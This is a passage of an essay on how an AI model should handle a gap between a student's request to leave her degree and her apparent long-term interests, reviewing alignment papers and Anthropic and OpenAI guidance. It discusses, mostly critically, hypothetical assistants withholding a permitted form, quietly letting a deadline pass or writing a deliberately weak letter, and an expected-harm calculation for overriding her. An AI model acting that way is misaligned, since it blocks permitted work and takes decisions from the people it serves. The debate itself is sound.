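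### Correcting facts and predicting values

None of these experiments directly tests how well an AI corrects a user's factual mistakes, but researchers could measure this without observing an idealized self. They could find out which medicine works better, have the AI tell the pneumonia patient, and see whether he changes his request. They could also check whether he still wants the better medicine after reading an independent source. The AI doesn't need a detailed model of his character, because it can rely on his wish to get well. The case for letting AI systems correct facts therefore depends mainly on how often they get the facts right and whether they can identify the false belief that led to a request.

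The evidence that AI systems can predict what a person would value on reflection is much weaker. Most of the systems predict the person as they are, and often do no better than a guess based on the average person. Blair and colleagues predicted people's views after a short period of reflection, but their predictions used the same dialogue that had shaped those views. The simulated future selves changed people's decisions, but no one showed that the simulated lives were accurate.

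A better test would keep the prediction secret. Researchers could record what an AI expects a woman to think of teaching after a year in the classroom, tell neither her nor anyone advising her, and compare the prediction with her view a year later. They would also need to check that the prediction was more accurate than a guess based on how other new teachers felt. A system that passed would be good at predicting how experience changes people, which would be useful to someone choosing a career. Passing the test still wouldn't settle whether Paul's future approval of banking should outweigh his present horror of it.

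## What should an AI do when a person's request and their considered interests seem to differ?

On Monday, a second-year chemistry student called Beth asks an AI assistant to help her leave her degree by Friday. The assistant can read her email, draft letters and submit forms through her university account. It also keeps a record of their past conversations. In October, Beth wanted to leave after failing a lab report, but a week later she was relieved that she hadn't. She has often said she wants to develop new medicines. From this, the assistant estimates that she would probably regret leaving.

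Beth's request therefore seems to conflict with her considered interests, meaning what she would want on reflection. But the assistant's estimate of those interests rests on one bad week and some remarks about medicines, and she may talk to it mainly when she is anxious. Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can predict well what a person would want on reflection.

Part of the conflict may come from a simple mistake. Beth thinks leaving is the only way to avoid her January exams, but her university would let her suspend her studies for a year. Hardly anyone would object to the assistant telling her this. It is harder to say what the assistant should do if she reads the rules and still wants to leave.

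### What may the assistant say to change her mind?

Kazeev and Phan would have the assistant aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, while staying accurate, honest and lawful. They borrow this structure from constrained optimization, where a system looks for the best option among those that satisfy every constraint. They would judge advice by its results, not by whether the user liked hearing it, so the assistant shouldn't just tell Beth that her plan sounds brave.

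Judging advice by results can also reward deception. If exaggerating chemists' salaries kept Beth on the course and she was later glad, a system trained on results would learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. They regard paternalism as the counterpart of flattery, since both involve deceiving people, whether to improve their lives or to win their approval. Their honesty requirement rules out both. The assistant could still choose its framing, its emphasis and the order in which it tells Beth things, as an honest doctor does. Those choices could influence her a lot. For example, it could begin with her relief in October or with the fact that she hasn't mentioned enjoying a lecture since.

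This position avoids much of the trouble with idealized selves, because checking a salary figure doesn't require knowing what an informed Beth would want. But it doesn't settle what would count as a good result. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that educational advice could aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion, and they leave the choice to the user's own goal. Where people reasonably disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan want the AI to present the range of reasonable views. Beth's own goal is in doubt, however, and whether she should leave depends on it. Leaving is probably a bad choice if she wants to become a medicinal chemist, but it may be a good one if her goal is to stop dreading Mondays.

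### Aiming at how her life goes

*We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies offer at least one mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Users would have to turn it on. Developers would ask users days or weeks later about regret, clarity and progress towards goals, and could use established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. In this mode the assistant would question Beth's decision and briefly explain why, citing her stated goals or the evidence. She could overrule it or switch to another mode.

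A longer view doesn't always favour staying. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but over several weeks the answers can delay an honest look at the relationship. Similarly, an assistant that soothed Beth every Sunday night for a year might have helped keep her on a course she disliked.

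In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should avoid harm and also actively support human flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships. They recognize that such a system could become paternalistic by pushing everyone towards a few approved values. They therefore distinguish "consented guidance", where people authorize a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", where someone else sets or enforces the goals.

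Consent partly answers the worry about alienation. If Beth has actually asked the assistant to hold her to her goals, she needn't care what a hypothetical version of herself would want. But her consent may not cover this decision. If she turned on a well-being mode in September to stop herself wasting evenings on her phone, she hardly agreed to let it argue with her about leaving university. It is also unclear whether her consent still counts if she has since given up the goals behind it. Anderson and colleagues accept that letting people opt in doesn't remove all paternalism, because default settings, labels and framing can still steer them.

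Measuring regret also gives developers limited information. They can ask Beth how she feels about the life she chose, but they can't learn how she would have felt about the other one. If she stays and is content in March, she might have been just as content had she left. Her answer may also depend on when they ask, as it did for the woman who went to sea.

### A friend, a tutor or a clerk?

A good university tutor could help Beth without any theory of her idealized self. The tutor would ask what had happened, make sure she knew she could suspend her studies, perhaps suggest that she sleep on it, and then sign the form without ringing her parents.

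Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton defended a view of this kind in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that an AI should be aligned with norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than with people's preferences, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. This avoids the problem of too many idealized selves because the AI doesn't have to consult them, just as a tutor can teach a student without ranking all the lives the student might lead.

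The difficulty is deciding which role the assistant has. A clerk would process Beth's form without comment, while an old friend might tell her bluntly that she was making a mistake. An assistant that helps with her essays, email and worries is a little like both. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting users choose between a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. This would often help, but someone about to act rashly is likely to choose the concierge.

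Kazeev and Phan agree that matching preferences is the wrong target, but they object to settling the norms by negotiation. If some of the negotiators have harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. Even ordinary interests could cause trouble. Universities want fees and many parents want their children to graduate, so they might agree that assistants should discourage students from leaving. *Constructive Alignment* objects instead that approaches based on agreement bring in more people's values but don't deal with how AI systems change those values over time.

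### Has she changed her mind or lost her nerve?

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines a personal AI advisor that keeps one model of its user as she is and another of the person she aspires to be. The advisor recommends whatever seems likely to bring the two closer together. Beth's aspirational self has presumably been a chemist who works on new medicines, but she now tells the assistant that she doesn't want to be a chemist.

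Lang considers three explanations for a disagreement like this. The assistant may have misunderstood Beth from the start, her values may have changed, or she may still want to be a chemist but disown the ambition because living up to it is hard, a form of weakness of will. Lang's Anchoring Problem is the difficulty of deciding whether to keep to someone's earlier values or follow their latest ones. An advisor that always kept to Beth's earlier values would never let her grow, but if it always followed her latest ones, it would accept any excuse.

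If she says she *never* wanted to be a chemist, the assistant's model of her was probably wrong, and if she says she *no longer* wants to be one, she has probably changed. But a student who is losing her nerve might sincerely say either.

Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard to distinguish two kinds of conflict between desires. Some desires conflict only because there isn't time for both, as when a traveller with one day in a town must choose between a hike and a concert. Others conflict because each belongs to an outlook that rejects the other. Beth, for example, might feel on some days that chemistry is her vocation and on others that it is pointless. On this account, weakness of will occurs only in the second kind of conflict, where someone acts on the outlook she doesn't endorse when she deliberates.

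Lang thinks the advisor should support the outlook the person endorses by default, but not always, because the one they don't endorse may be the beginning of a new aspiration. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong and feeling guilty about it. An advisor that followed Huck's considered values would have told him to turn Jim in.

Lang proposes "a middle ground between paternalism and docility", in which the advisor and the user reason together. The assistant would ask Beth what had changed since the summer, remind her of October and explain why it had doubts. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden and important change than for a small one with an obvious cause. It wouldn't veto her decision or coerce her, but it might decline to revise its picture of her until she gave it a reason to.

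This goes further than the other positions towards answering Rosati's worry about authority, because the assistant has to offer reasons that the actual Beth can accept, and she can respond. But the exchange is unequal, because the assistant can search everything she has told it for a year, while she may be tired, upset and unable to put a good reason into words. People are often right about such decisions before they can explain them. Asking Beth for an explanation is a sensible way for the assistant to decide what to believe about her, but she shouldn't have to win an argument with it before she can leave.

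### How much may the assistant change what she wants?

Beth's preferences may shift during the conversation, which would make her later gratitude as poor a test of the advice as Paul's would be. *Constructive Alignment* therefore proposes limits on how an AI system may affect people's preferences, besides requiring that they endorse the outcome later. The system shouldn't set people's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values against one another. It shouldn't shift their preferences too far or too fast, or make their factual errors worse. When it is unsure what they want, it should prioritise keeping their options open. For Beth, this last rule favours suspending her studies, because she could still return or leave for good.

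The limit on shifting a person's preferences depends on how they compare with what the person would otherwise have wanted. Three invented cases illustrate how the strength of Beth's wish to stay on the course, on a scale from 0 to 100, might change over the week.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She talks to nobody | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The assistant argues for staying | 25 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 50 |
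| She talks to a good tutor | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 |

*Constructive Alignment* measures influence by adding up the daily gaps between what happens and the baseline. If the baseline is that Beth talks to nobody, the assistant's arguments have an influence of 5 + 10 + 20 + 25 + 30 = 90. If the baseline is a talk with a good tutor, the total is 0 + 0 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. With a limit of 50, the second baseline allows the assistant to argue for staying, but the first does not. Saying nothing would break the limit under the second baseline, because it would leave her 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 points below where a tutor would have brought her, a total of 75.

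The paper says that the right baseline varies, and suggests a human tutor as the baseline in educational settings. It also grants that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when someone is already on a harmful path, such as addiction, and that designers must decide which changes count as improvements. The approach is therefore a useful answer to the problem of manufactured approval, but designers must judge what is good for Beth before they can use it to decide how much influence is too much.

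An assistant could try to avoid that judgement by following a stricter rule. Micah Carroll and colleagues considered allowing an AI to act only if the result would be at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a cautious system would often do nothing. In Beth's case, doing nothing until Friday would make her miss her deadline.

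### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that the models don't always live up to it. Carlsmith also wrote the essay on the limits of idealized values.

Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider what users ask for, their deeper goals and their long-term flourishing. They also want it to respect users' right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". In their example, a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. Askell and colleagues also warn against making too many assumptions about what someone "really" wants, and they consider it a failing to lecture people who haven't asked for ethical guidance.

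They treat a person's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Beth presumably doesn't want to become good at writing withdrawal letters, so the assistant can draft hers. If she asked it every evening whether she should stay, the same test might lead it to encourage her to talk to her friends or her tutor as well. This is a much narrower use of reflection than asking what an ideal advisor would want her to do with her life.

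Claude is supposed to serve people's long-term interests without imposing its own idea of the good, by drawing on what people have learned about being a good presence in someone's life. People generally see flattery and manipulation as corrosive, moralizing as disrespectful, and honesty and support for someone's growth as signs of care. This is close to the view that an assistant should follow the norms of its role. Askell and colleagues also forbid white lies and want Claude to be open about any part of a task it won't do properly. So an assistant that disapproved of Beth's decision couldn't write her a deliberately weak letter without telling her.

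OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that OpenAI's models should follow a chain of command that includes instructions from the company, developers and users, even when some people would dislike the result in a particular case. The company aims to benefit humanity, but this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It gives human autonomy and intellectual freedom as reasons. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users "make their own best decisions", giving critical feedback where it is useful but not steering them towards an agenda. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also lets users and developers change many defaults.

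OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe more protective additions. In October 2025 the company added a section that discourages language likely to isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. In December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which call for early intervention and encourage involving parents or other trusted adults when there are credible risks. An update in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, such as Beth's belief that she has to leave to avoid her exams.

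Both companies' guidance seems to lead to much the same conversation with Beth. The assistant would correct her mistake about the exams, perhaps mention October, and then help her if she still wanted to leave. The reasons differ, since Anthropic wants Claude to help out of care for users' flourishing, whereas OpenAI wants its models to follow legitimate instructions. Neither company has the assistant obey an idealized Beth instead of the actual one.

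### Advising and acting

Evidence about Beth's interests can be a good reason to tell her something, but it doesn't give the assistant permission to act on those interests. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would be better off with an operation still needs the patient's consent. People seem to make a similar distinction with AI. In the study by Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, participants were about three times as likely to turn down an assistant that would act for them as one that would only advise.

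In September 2025, OpenAI added two principles for AI agents that are relevant to this question. The first is that an agent, like a consultant working under a contract, may act only with the client's explicit or implicit agreement about permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The second is that an agent should prefer reversible actions, and minimize and disclose irreversible ones.

Beth asked for help with leaving, so the agreement clearly covers drafting the letter. It also covers submitting the form if she has asked the assistant to handle the whole process. It does not cover emailing her tutor to say that she is struggling or applying for a suspension in her name, even if an informed Beth would have been grateful. Before submitting the form, the assistant should tell her that she will lose her place and ask her to confirm. Because this step is hard to undo, the assistant should ask even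 if it thinks leaving is a wonderful idea and she is unlikely to regret it.

It also matters how the assistant fails to do what Beth asked. If it openly declines to submit the form, she can do it herself in ten minutes. If it says it will submit the form and then lets the deadline pass, it has taken the decision away from her. The difference shrinks as people hand over more of their affairs. For someone who hasn't dealt with her own paperwork for years and doesn't know how to reach the right office, even an open refusal on Friday afternoon may take the decision away.

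### When could it be right to override her?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good, against their will. Even opponents of paternalism usually allow some interference when a person doesn't know what they are doing. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill considers a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. By the same reasoning, if Beth had told the assistant to submit the form at noon and it discovered at five to twelve that she was wrong about the exams, it could reasonably hold the form until it had reached her. But this justifies only a delay, because once she knew the rules, the assistant would have no mistake left to protect her from.

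The case for going further is strongest if Beth has asked for it. Suppose she told the assistant in September that she always wants to quit before exams, and that if she asked to leave during term, it should make her wait a week. Waiting a week now would mean missing Friday's deadline and staying for another term. The assistant would be following an instruction from the actual Beth, not a hypothetical self, and what happened in October suggests that she knew herself well.

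A simple calculation seems to support holding the form back. Suppose that leaving by mistake would do Beth 100 units of harm and staying another term by mistake would do her 20. If there is a 70 percent chance that leaving is a mistake, the expected harm is 0.7 × 100 = 70 from leaving and 0.3 × 20 = 6 from staying. Staying has the lower expected harm whenever the chance that leaving is a mistake is above one in six. By this calculation, the assistant should hold back the form above that threshold, even if it thinks she would probably be right to leave.

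That conclusion should make us suspicious of the calculation. An irreversible step nearly always looks worse than another few months of the same, so similar calculations would justify obstructing resignations, divorces and emigration. The numbers also depend on Beth's values, which are in dispute here, unlike in the case of the glass of bleach. If she has come to hate chemistry, she might rate the harm of another term at 90.

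The assistant's predictions of regret are also likely to be wrong more often than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 1,000 students ask for help with leaving and 200 of them would regret it. An assistant that is right about 70 percent of the students in each group will correctly identify 140 of those 200, but it will also wrongly expect regret from 240 of the other 800. Of the 380 students it expects to regret leaving, 63 percent would be glad they left. Those 240 students lose a few minutes if the assistant only mentions its doubts, but they lose a term if it holds back their forms.

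Better predictions would not remove every objection. If an assistant stopped Beth whenever it expected her to be disappointed, it would interrupt the trial and error that Railton described, and she would learn less about what suits her. She might also reasonably want to make this decision herself, even if she knew the assistant would probably make it better.

Her instruction in September gives the assistant a good reason to remind her of what she said and to ask her to sleep on it. But if she says on Thursday that she remembers September and still wants to leave, the assistant has two instructions from the same person, and holding back the form would mean enforcing the older one against her. She could have made an arrangement with her university or a friend that she knew she couldn't cancel, but she didn't. As long as she understands what she is giving up and can make decisions for herself,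 the assistant should submit the form on Friday.
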